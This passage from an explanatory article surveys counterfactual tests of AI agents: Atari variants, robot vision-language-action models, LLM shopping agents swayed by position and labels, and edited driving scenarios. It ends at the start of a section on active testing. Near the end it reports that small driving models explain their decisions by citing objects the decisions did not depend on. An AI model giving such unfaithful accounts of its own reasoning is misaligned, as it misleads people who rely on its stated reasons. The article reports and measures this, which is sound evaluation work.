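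The agents played 32 variants of 17 games. On the 15 variants that people also played, IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10, and the other standard agents generally did worse. Some of the scores show how varied the failures were:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
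| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: enemies disappear | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| MsPacman: new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The Pong result is convincing because the edit disables one suspected cue and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. Kangaroo provides weaker evidence. Players of the original game can score by punching monkeys, but without monkeys they have to collect fruit or reach the baby kangaroo. An agent that never learned to do either scores zero whether or not a cue has misled it. The Breakout result shows that the agent depends on the appearance of the paddle and ball, but the PPO agent sees the screen in grey, so it sees a new colour as a different brightness, which may make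 the ball harder to detect.

The human comparison also has limits. The groups were small, and everyone played the altered version last, after the most practice. People also already know that a parked car is harmless. Their scores show that a variant is not harder for someone with that knowledge, but it may still be very unfamiliar to an agent that has seen only one version of one game.

An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), adds another control by training new PPO agents directly on the variants. Agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy opponent, while agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1. The same algorithm can therefore learn the altered game from the same kind of images. In Kangaroo without enemies, however, agents trained on the variant also scored zero, which is another reason not to conclude much from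 the zero in the table.

### Why attention maps misled observers

An *importance map* highlights the parts of the image that most influence an agent's choice of action. Evaluators can use one without altering the game, but it may not reveal the shortcut in Pong. For the Pong agents, the map highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent was tracking the ball and watching its opponent, as a good player would.

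The map was accurate, but it shows only which parts of the image matter, not how the agent uses them. An agent might watch the opponent's paddle to aim its return shot or to estimate the ball's height, and the map would highlight the paddle in both cases. Testing with the lazy opponent distinguishes the two uses, because only an agent that estimates the ball's height from the paddle should start missing the ball.

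### Robots that follow the scene

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. For the robot to pick up the right object, the model must identify the object from the instruction and locate it in the image. But each training task often has its own scene, so the scene alone or the instruction alone may predict the right movement.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They first deleted the instruction. A robot that depends on instructions would then have no way to know what to do, but the models often completed the task anyway. The researchers also kept familiar scenes and gave *counterfactual instructions*, which ask for a different task that is possible in the same scene. They recorded how often the robot did the new task and how often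 it did the one it had practised there. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Normal instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The last column is the most informative because it shows that OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in most trials, rather than moving aimlessly.

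Success without an instruction differed greatly between groups of tasks, which the averages don't show. In one group, all ten tasks share the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. Without it, success in that group fell to 10.0 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, 3.4 per cent for π0 and 10.2 per cent for π0.5. A robot that always did the same task would score 10 per cent.

*LangForce* (2026) describes a related but different experiment. A model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model trained with them. Because a model can score nearly as well on this benchmark without instructions, the results don't establish whether the second model used its instructions. Evaluators could run the same check on any pool of tests by training a model without access to the supposed cause and measuring how much its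 score falls.

### Robots that follow the instruction to the wrong place

*When Vision Overrides Language* suggests that these robots respond too little to words. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite problem in some of them. It tested six models, including the three in the table above, and recorded where the gripper first closed.

In the first test, the requested object swapped places with another one and the instruction stayed the same. Five of the models almost always reached for the place where the requested object had been during training. π0.5 usually did so too, but found the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. The models may have reached for the old place because the scene triggered the movement learned with it, or because the instruction triggered a memory of where the object used to be.

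To separate the possible explanations, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene unchanged but asked for a different object, choosing cases in which each explanation predicted a different destination. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the destination for the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training, although it was now somewhere else. For these three models, the instruction changed the movement but overrode what the camera showed.

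The two studies agree that OpenVLA-OFT follows the scene. They are also reasonably consistent on π0, which rarely succeeded without an instruction. π0.5 is harder to explain, because it often did the old task in one study, while in the other it followed the new request but went to an outdated location. This may be partly because many of the counterfactual instructions from Fang and colleagues concerned objects that had only been in the background during training, or had not appeared at all. The model had no learned location for such an object and may have relied on the scene instead. The shortcut a test reveals can therefore depend on which learned habits the agent can use in that test.

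The distinction affects which repairs work. Fang and colleagues proposed strengthening the influence of language by predicting one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerating the difference. This raised π0.5's success on their counterfactual tasks from 13.2 to as much as 21.7 per cent. But when Zhang and colleagues tried it with objects moved, successful reaches for a can of alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. The robot mostly grasped the butter, which now stood where the soup used to be.

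An edit can also be too small to reveal a failure. In another set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 reached every object that had been moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 per cent of those moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24 per cent of those moved farther.

### Ruling out unfamiliarity

A robot might fail a counterfactual instruction because it has never practised the movement. Fang and colleagues tested this by repeating one group of tasks with the same instructions and requested objects, but without the object that the robot had learned to pick up in each scene. Average success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, and the share of trials in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent. The required movement was no more familiar than before, so the old object must have been drawing the robot away. But 60 per cent of attempts still failed, and some of those failures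 may well reflect missing skill.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a stricter control, which it calls *kinematic isolation*: the test requires only movements and locations that occurred in training. In one task, the robot has to pick one of two objects, which the instruction identifies either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). During training, the red object was at the bottom whenever the instruction said "red". The test puts it at the top. It also asks for the top or bottom object in an arrangement that did not go with those words before. The table shows how often each model grasped the correct object, in percentages:

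| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |

Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. A model that was merely confused by the new arrangement should score near that. π0.5 did, and it often stopped partway. GR00T-N1.6 scored 5 per cent on the colours, which is too far below chance for confusion to explain. It had learned to move down in response to "red", wherever the red object was. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object regardless of the instruction, so its 95 per cent on "red" is not evidence that it recognised the colour.

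Another test in the same study closely resembles the textbook case of causal confusion. The robot had to pack a burger and then fries. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, so one remaining burger always meant that the first step was done. When the researchers started an episode with a single burger, the models went straight to the fries, even though they had packed burgers many times before and the instruction had not changed.

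The models also did badly when they had to combine familiar steps in a new order. They had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. They succeeded in 0 to 15 per cent of trials when asked for fries and then a drink, compared with 40 to 75 per cent for the practised sequences. Many reached for the burger first. These failures are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a new sequence is harder to plan even if each step is familiar.

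Zhang and colleagues tested two routes inside π0.5 by which the words of an instruction can influence the movement. The words can help the model locate the named object in the image, and that location then guides the arm. They can also affect the movement directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn during 200 trials with moved objects. The unmodified model reached the object in 29 trials, by a stricter count than the earlier 42. The model reached it in none with the image route blocked and in 64 with the direct route blocked. In the original scenes, the model still succeeded in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not have shown that this route was harmful.

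Strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one, without further training, raised success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent on one set of tasks with moved objects. In many of its failures, π0.5 must therefore already have been able to pick up the object at its new location. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity does not fully explain the failures, but the test requires access to the model's internals.

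The same work also shows that attention maps can mislead about what a robot will do. After an object moved, the part of π0.5 that processes the object's name attended to the new location at 6.4 times the average for the image, but the arm still usually went to the old location. The map would have correctly suggested that the model had found the object, but it would also have suggested that the arm would reach for it, which it usually didn't.

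### GroundFscore

Robot trials are slow, so Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, devised a score that needs none. GroundFscore compares the movement a model predicts for a recorded situation with the movement it predicts after an edit. A *null edit* should leave the movement unchanged, and a *causal edit* should change it by a known amount. The researchers used both kinds for each of three inputs:

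| Input | Null edit | Causal edit |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Add an object out of the gripper's way | Move the target |
| Instruction | Rephrase it | Name another object |
| The robot's own motion | Approach the same position differently | Make the gripper close on nothing |

For null edits, the *spurious response* R is the average size of the change in the predicted movement, divided by the size of the correct movement. For causal edits, the *causal sensitivity* S is the average share of the required change that the model makes:

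R = average of ‖π(edited) − π(original)‖ / ‖a*‖

S = average of ⟨π(edited) − π(original), Δa*⟩ / ‖Δa*‖²

Here π is the model's prediction, a* is the correct movement before the edit, and Δa* is the change the edit requires. The angle brackets count only the part of the model's change that goes in the required direction. If the target moves ten centimetres to the left and the predicted movement shifts four centimetres to the left, S is 0.4. Both values are limited to the range from 0 to 1 and combined as

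GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

If S is 0.4 and R is 0.2, the score is 0.53. A model that ignores an input has a perfect R of 0, but its S is also 0, so its score is 0.

An evaluator who used only null edits would have preferred the worse robot in a comparison between a standard model, a fine-tuned π0.5, and a model trained without the wrist camera. The standard model reached for a distracting object near the camera in 68 per cent of trials, compared with 12 per cent for the model without the wrist camera. However, removing the camera also reduced how often the robot selected the instructed object, from 88 to 48 per cent of trials, and its success on ordinary tasks, from 42 to 26 per cent. Its GroundFscore for vision fell from 0.28 to 0.16.

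Liu and colleagues computed the scores from 100 recorded situations and compared them with failures in real trials that tested for the same shortcuts. Across 36 trained models, GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the absence of these failures. The correlation was 0.31 for ordinary task success, 0.44 for the null edits alone and 0.38 for the causal edits alone.

The score also helps measure the effect of extra data. Increasing the number of ordinary demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 raised success from 30 to 48 per cent, but the average GroundFscore rose only from 0.21 to 0.25. The robot still lifted its gripper after 80 per cent of empty grasps, down from 86. With training data designed to break the shortcuts, the same increase in demonstrations raised success from 48 to 96 per cent and the score from 0.36 to 0.66.

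The correlation of 0.72 may be lower elsewhere, because many of the 36 models were trained with the researchers' own method, which targets the same three kinds of shortcut that the score and the trials measure. Every causal edit needs two expert recordings from the same starting state to establish the correct change. The score is an open-loop test that compares predictions for single moments, so it cannot show how errors build up.

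### Shopping agents and shuffled products

In software, an evaluator can often change many features at once and run thousands of trials. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a good product for a typical person. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, such as toothpaste and office lamps. Across these pages, they shuffled the products' positions, assigned labels at random ("Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only 3 Remaining") and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

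Unfamiliarity is much less of a problem in this design, because a page with the products in another order is as ordinary as the original. And since the products are placed at random, better ones are no more likely to appear in the top row, so an agent's preference for that row cannot be a preference for quality.

The researchers estimated all the effects together with a *conditional logit* model. It gives each product a utility U, which is the sum of separate contributions from its position, labels, price, rating, reviews and identity. The probability that the agent picks product j is

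P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k),

where the sum covers all eight products. Adding 1 to a product's utility multiplies its odds by about 2.7. These were some of the estimates:

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column instead of fourth | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column instead of fourth | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
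| "Sponsored" | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall Pick" | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |

If all eight products were identical and position had no effect, each would be chosen 12.5 per cent of the time. By these estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5 per cent of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27 per cent of the time. Position also affected choices between products that differed in price. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price.

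The labels are harder to judge, because whether a label is a spurious cue depends on how the shop awards it. "Overall Pick" raised a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to 24.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 42.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The label carried no information in the experiment, but the agents could not know that, and in a real shop it might reflect sales or returns. Position could also be informative in a shop that ranks its best products first, although it would be difficult to justify Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the middle columns and GPT-4.1's preference for the first column that way.

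Shopping usually has no single right answer, so the researchers also built pages that had one. All the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 per cent of trials. The study had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether people would have done better. The logit model adds up the effects of the features, so it could miss the effect of a label that matters only in a certain position.

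Telling the agents to ignore position did not reduce the position effects much, and the effects persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list with no images. However, the effects could change abruptly with a new model version. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top.

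## Paired and edited driving scenarios

Editing a street scene is harder than shuffling the products on a web page, because moving one object can block the road, hide a pedestrian or change what other drivers do. Much of the work on edited scenes uses CARLA, an open-source simulator in which an agent uses simulated sensor data to drive a car through traffic that reacts to it.

The usual CARLA benchmarks reuse scenarios and objects from the agents' training, so a high score may reflect memorised patterns. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of routes covering 17 classes of edit.

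### Changing one thing on a route

Each pair has an ordinary route and an edited one. The ordinary route might contain a standard CARLA construction site that blocks the car's lane. The edited route uses the same stretch of road, starting positions and traffic settings, but its construction site has no warning sign. Routes are short, 219 metres on average, and contain at most one scenario, which makes a failure easy to trace. The agent drives both routes with three random seeds, and the tester compares the results.

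The two versions of a scenario start out alike but soon diverge. If the agent swerves in only one, the surrounding traffic reacts, and the differences that follow are part of the edit's effect. Chance also produces differences. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) note in *Beyond Infraction Scores* that repeating a CARLA run with the same seed does not reproduce it, so one run of each version is not enough.

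An edit can also make a route impossible. If a new obstacle leaves a gap narrower than the car, every agent fails, whatever cues it uses. Gerstenecker and colleagues check for this by running PDMLite-F2D, a rule-based driving program that gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator. Any route it completes is solvable. They extended the program to handle the new scenarios, so its high score does not show that hand-written rules cope better with surprises than learned ones.

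A failure by the reference driver is harder to interpret. Bulat and colleagues built 12 scenes in which a vending machine stuck out into the lane by different amounts. By their measurements, the car could get past in all 12, but the same rule-based driver hit the machine in every run. A tester who relied on that driver would have discarded 12 usable scenes. Bulat and colleagues instead measure the free width and compare it with the width of the car plus a safety margin.

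### Results for seven models

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models. A run counts as a success if the car completes the route in time and without an infraction. The table shows success rates in percentages:

| Driver | Input | Ordinary routes | Edited routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Front camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0% |
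| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | Front camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | Exact object positions | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% |

The seven learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent in relative terms. Their mean success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63 to 48 per cent. PlanT 2.0's rate fell by 27 points, so it went from success to failure in at least 27 per cent of the comparisons, and in more if some edits turned failures into successes.

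Newer models do better on the edited routes, but they still succeed less often there than on ordinary routes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model called BridgeDrive succeeded on 95.0 per cent of ordinary routes and 75.0 per cent of edited ones. TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++, scored 93.3 and 70.7 per cent. Their relative losses, 21.1 and 24.3 per cent, are close to the average for the original seven models.

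*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raised BridgeDrive's success rate on the edited routes to 94.0 per cent without changing the model. It added a system of driving skills, such as passing an obstacle, that can take over the steering or the speed. However, coding agents had refined the skills using records of earlier runs on the same benchmark. The result shows that engineers can fix these failures once they know about them, but not how the system would handle edits its developers had not seen.

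### Which edits test for a cue

Gerstenecker and colleagues divide the 17 classes into four categories. The last column below shows the average relative change for HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, the four models that drove the ordinary routes reliably.

| Category | Edits | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Construction site to the right of the road; construction site in the opposite lane; printed picture of a child or a red light; harmless object on or near the road; crowd on the pavement | −4.4% |
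| Steering | Construction site with parts removed or replaced; car parked at an odd angle; unfamiliar obstacle | −33.6% |
| Braking | Partly covered stop sign; car ahead brakes without brake lights; ordinary car takes the right of way instead of an emergency vehicle; animal instead of a pedestrian; pedestrian steps out from behind an unfamiliar object | −7.2% |
| Behaviour | Pedestrian crosses beside a construction site; pedestrians walk along the lane; road fully blocked; wall across the road | −53.6% |

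The combined score is the harmonic mean of the success rate SR and the driving score DS, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR).

If no run succeeds, SR is zero and so is HM, even if the car drove most of the way.

The robustness edits present a possible cue without a reason to act on it. Several steering and braking edits instead remove the warning sign, the brake lights or the emergency vehicle's appearance but leave the obstruction or danger. Both kinds of edit can reveal reliance on a cue. Scenarios with an animal or an unfamiliar obstacle mainly test whether the agent recognises new things as reasons to brake or steer.

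The behaviour category has the largest fall but provides the least evidence about spurious cues. For the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane, the ordinary route has no scenario, so the comparison is between driving down an open road and handling a situation that the agent never met in training. A model could fail because it never learned to stop and wait. The overall figure of 22.8 per cent mixes such failures with reliance on cues, so it measures neither.

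Relative changes are also unstable when a model does badly on the ordinary routes. UniAD's combined score for steering rose by 84.2 per cent after the edits, but only from about 7 to 13 points out of 100.

### Construction sites without the sign or the cones

A standard CARLA construction site has a large warning sign and traffic cones, and the car must leave its lane to get past. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed these parts separately:

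| Model | Edit | Combined score before | Combined score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Cones removed, large sign left in the lane | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| TransFuser++ | Large sign removed | 33.15 | 0.00 |
| SimLingo | Large sign removed | 75.74 | 56.12 |

The clearest evidence comes from PlanT 2.0, which succeeded in every run with the cones and in none without them, although the sign still blocked its way. It receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so a poor camera image can't explain its failures.

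The robustness edits support the same explanation. When a construction site stood in the neighbouring lane, PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre, as if the site were in its own lane. It did the same for a single mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone would stand at a CARLA construction site. PlanT 2.0 thus steered around harmless objects placed like cones but failed to steer around an obstruction without cones. An evaluator needs both kinds of test to tell whether an agent is responding to an obstruction or to a cue that usually accompanies it. Unfamiliarity alone might explain the collisions, but it poorly explains the swerves, because PlanT 2.0 had learned that manoeuvre for real construction sites.

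The drop to zero for TransFuser++ is weaker evidence, because the model often failed even with the sign in place. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that it had learned the construction site's lidar signature, since SimLingo, which has no lidar, had a much smaller drop. But the two models differ in many other ways. A more direct test would delete the sign from the lidar data and leave it in the camera image, then do the reverse.

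The samples are also small. The 100 pairs are split into 17 classes, so each class has about six on average, and the construction class is divided further by which part is missing. The small sample size matters little for a change from 100 to 0, but it matters more for SimLingo's loss of 20 points.

### Objects that should make no difference

Irrelevant objects mostly had little effect on the models' driving. On the robustness routes, the combined score rose by 4.1 per cent for HiP-AD and fell by 2.2 per cent for TransFuser++, 5.9 per cent for SimLingo and 13.7 per cent for PlanT 2.0. These results suggest that driving models do not respond to every familiar object wherever it stands. An agent can depend on a warning sign to start a lane change and still not react to a sign that is off the road.

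Some reactions don't show up in the scores. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10 per cent slower on the edited robustness routes. Beside a construction site in the next lane, SimLingo slowed down and prepared to change lanes, but usually drove on. A run like that can still count as a success, so comparing speed and steering as well as final outcomes helps testers measure the effect of a cue.

Gerstenecker and colleagues require normal driving beside a large crowd, although slowing down there is not necessarily a mistake, as with slowing down at an empty pedestrian crossing. They included the crowd because pedestrians appear in the current CARLA scenarios only when they matter to the task, so a model trained on those scenarios could learn that any pedestrian requires a reaction. A model trained on real driving would have less opportunity to learn that rule because real streets have many bystanders.

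The braking edits also caused fairly small losses, averaging 7.2 per cent. One edit switched off the brake lights of the car ahead to test whether an agent can judge distance and deceleration without them. If the five braking classes have similar numbers of routes, failing every route without brake lights would have lowered the category's score by about a fifth, so the four models probably did not all depend on the lights.

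A different braking edit did reveal a likely shortcut. In CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the self-driving car's right of way at junctions. When an ordinary car did so, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions. They seem to have learned to rely on whether the other vehicle looks like an ambulance or police car, instead of responding to its movement.

Covering parts of stop signs raised SimLingo's rate of stop violations from 6 to 33 per cent. SimLingo still stopped, but too far from the line, and CARLA penalised it for that. From the violation rate alone, a tester might wrongly conclude that SimLingo had failed to recognise the signs.

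### Unfamiliar obstacles and blocked roads

Large unfamiliar obstacles in the lane reduced the four models' combined scores to between 11 and 23. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models avoid known types of object and have no general concept of free space. This is plausible, but a new obstacle usually differs from the old one in size and shape as well as appearance, and any of these differences could cause the failure.

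Bulat and colleagues designed scenes that separate these factors better. Each of the 14 roadside objects extends half a metre into the car's path and leaves about eight metres free. If an agent passes one object and hits another, the available space cannot explain the difference.

In one test, an obstacle blocks the whole road, and the car must stop and wait 60 seconds until the obstacle disappears. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5 per cent in this test and TransFuser++'s by 26.7 per cent. In another test, a wall, usually printed with a picture of a street, blocks the road. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo sometimes planned a path along the printed road. TransFuser++ drove into the wall even though its lidar measured a solid surface, so the picture cannot fully explain the failures.

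Further training can teach the agent the missing behaviour without showing it this exact scene. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trained a model on situations that arose from its own driving, including the moments before an expert had to take over. The model then slowed and stopped at blocked roads, where SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed. Its success rate on the edited routes was about 8 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. This suggests that many of the earlier collisions came from a lack of experience with stopping for obstacles rather than from following a misleading cue.

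Blocked roads also expose a flaw in the driving score. Bulat and colleagues placed two parked cars on either side of a road and narrowed the gap in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to nothing. The test car was 1.84 metres wide, and they counted gaps under 2.30 metres as blocked. Four widths fell below that limit, and each agent drove them three times:

| Driver | Behaviour in 12 blocked runs | Driving score when blocked | Driving score overall |
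|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Hit the cars in all 12 | 52.2 | 67.8 |
| TransFuser++ | Stopped in all 12 | 40.6 | 65.6 |
| TFv6 | Stopped in all 12 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| BridgeDrive | Hit the cars in all 12 | 36.1 | 62.7 |
| Rule-based driver | Stopped in all 12 | 37.8 | 59.2 |

SimLingo scored the highest of these five drivers because pushing past the parked cars let it complete more of the route, which outweighed the collision penalty. BridgeDrive's result shows that this doesn't always happen.

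Bulat and colleagues propose a score that rewards the right decision in both kinds of scene:

decision accuracy = ½ × [P(passes without contact | passable) + P(stops | blocked)].

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always drives on scores at most 0.5. An agent that passes cleanly in 75 per cent of the passable runs and stops in all the blocked ones scores 0.875. Averaged over the sets of scenes that include both passable and blocked runs, the rule-based driver scored 0.74 and TFv6, the best learned model, scored 0.60. Agents that stopped reliably at the parked cars still rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic before turning left, so stopping correctly in one setting is not evidence that an agent has learned a general rule about when to wait.

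### Deleting road users from recordings

Researchers also edit recordings of real traffic. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested models that predict a self-driving car's path over the next few seconds from a map and the movements of nearby road users. They deleted every road user who should not have influenced the car and checked whether the predictions changed.

Five people labelled each 20-second scene from Waymo's public driving data. They marked every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would affect a human driver, including doubtful cases. A road user counted as relevant if even one labeller marked it. On average, only 13 per cent of road users were relevant, so the edit removed most of the traffic.

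Each model proposed six paths. The error was the average distance between the car's real path and the closest of the six. Roelofs and colleagues then calculated

average absolute change = (1/n) × Σ |error after deletion − error before deletion|,

where n is the number of scenes. Suppose the error rises by 0.14 metres in one scene and falls by 0.14 metres in another. The average error stays the same, but the average absolute change is 0.14 metres.

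Across six trained models, the absolute change was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. This figure counts improvements as well as losses in accuracy. The average error rose by only about 2 to 8 per cent, because predictions improved in many scenes. For the MultiPath++ model, for example, the average error rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, while the absolute change was 0.141 metres. The error changed little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few.

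The number of deletions mattered a great deal:

| Road users deleted | Average absolute change in error, metres |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 |
| The same number of irrelevant ones | 0.051 |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 |

Deleting equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant road users shows that the models did distinguish between them, though imperfectly. The large effect of deleting all the irrelevant ones may be partly due to how unusual nearly empty roads are. Roelofs and colleagues mention this explanation, along with overfitting and the possibility that models use other vehicles to work out where the road is, even though they have a map. In some edited scenes, the predicted path turned right in the middle of a straight road, which would fit the last explanation.

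Training on more varied scenes helped. When the researchers randomly deleted stationary road users during training, one model's absolute change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and its ordinary error fell from 0.900 to 0.819. This doesn't settle the cause, because such training both weakens spurious correlations and exposes the model to emptier scenes.

In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) criticised the benchmark's labels and how it used them. Labellers were not expected to trace chains of influence. If the first car in a queue brakes, the fifth will eventually have to brake too, but a labeller might mark only the car directly ahead. The benchmark also deleted road users in groups, although people had judged them individually. Suppose two pedestrians block a path. Removing either one changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant, but removing both clears the way.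 A model that then predicts a different path is correct, but the benchmark counts the change as an error.

To avoid relying on human judgement, Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians. They ran each scene with and without a particular person, measured how far another pedestrian's path moved, and compared this with the change that six models predicted. For irrelevant people, the average error in the predicted change was between 0.02 and 0.05. For people who mattered, it was between 0.33 and 0.72, mainly because the models underestimated their influence. The models especially underestimated people who affected the pedestrian indirectly, through somebody else.

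These results don't refute the earlier ones, because Rahimi and colleagues deleted one person at a time and used simulated pedestrians, who behave more simply than real traffic. The finding also agrees with the small effect of deleting a few irrelevant road users.

### Driving models that explain their decisions

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they choose an action. If the reasoning identifies the real danger, hiding that danger should change the decision more often than hiding something irrelevant.

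Oh and Lee tested this in November 2026 with five small open models that take video and text as input. They trained one version of each model to describe an accident scene and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. Another version also had to reason about what would have prevented the accident. The researchers then masked parts of the frames before the collision. The table shows how often this changed the decisions of the models trained to reason about causes, in percentages:

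| Model | Cause of the accident masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 49.4 | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| InternVL2-2B | 45.1 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 38.2 | 37.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.4 | 54.6 | 51.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 50.8 | 51.9 | 51.3 |

The models trained without this reasoning showed the same lack of selectivity, but people changed their decisions much more often when the cause was hidden.

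The high rates for the background suggest that the models were responding to the mask itself or that their decisions were unstable. Running the unmasked video a second time would help separate these explanations, but the three conditions do not include this. If a model chose randomly among the three actions with probabilities of 20, 20 and 60 per cent, two runs on the same video would produce different actions 56 per cent of the time.

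The training made Qwen2.5-VL-3B more inclined to brake in general. The model chose to stop in 45.7 per cent of the cases that required it, up from 21.7 per cent without the added reasoning. But the share of ordinary videos without accidents in which it braked needlessly also rose, from 25 to 69 per cent. A test using only accident videos would have made the change look like better recognition of danger.

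Oh and Lee also inserted text into the ordinary videos. The rate of needless braking rose from 69 to 72 per cent with text about hazards and to 79 per cent with text unrelated to safety, which shows that the model's decisions depended on irrelevant text.

These results are strong evidence that a model can fluently explain a decision by mentioning an object that the decision did not depend on. They are weaker evidence about advanced driving systems, because the models had only one to seven billion parameters, judged recorded videos with only three possible actions, and often missed the need to stop even when nothing was masked.

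### Realism and the choice of edits

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation because CARLA's images and traffic are only roughly realistic. Many of the cues also come from CARLA itself, which has few kinds of objects and construction sites that always look much the same. An agent trained on real roads will have seen many kinds of construction site, so it may not depend on cones, but it may depend on something that CARLA doesn't simulate. Passing or failing a test in CARLA therefore doesn't directly show how an agent would behave on the road.

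Simulators that reconstruct streets from real recordings produce more realistic images. Bulat and colleagues consider them a natural next step, but say that the many repeated runs their method needs still take too much computation, and that nobody has worked out how to certify the measurements of a reconstructed scene. Editing such scenes can also add new cues. An inserted car may not line up with the background, and the picture may blur when the agent leaves the recorded path. A tester could check for this by inserting an irrelevant object with the same software. If the agent reacts to that too, the editing may be causing the reaction.

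Designing each pair also requires an idea of what might mislead the agent. Earlier open-loop tests, for example, had already shown that PlanT 2.0 was sensitive to the cones. If an agent relies on the colour of the road surface, and both versions of every route have the same surface, the comparison cannot reveal that reliance.

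## Choosing the next test from earlier results

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran the same 100 pairs of routes for every driving model, regardless of what the first few runs showed. Suppose a car drives normally past ten harmless objects but crashes at the first construction site without cones. An evaluator with 20 runs left would probably learn more from other construction sites than from more harmless objects. *Active testing* means using the results so far to choose the next test, in order to learn more from each trial. When there are thousands of candidate scenarios, a program has to make that choice.

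### How the loop works

As Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, describe it for a robot arm, the procedure is a loop:

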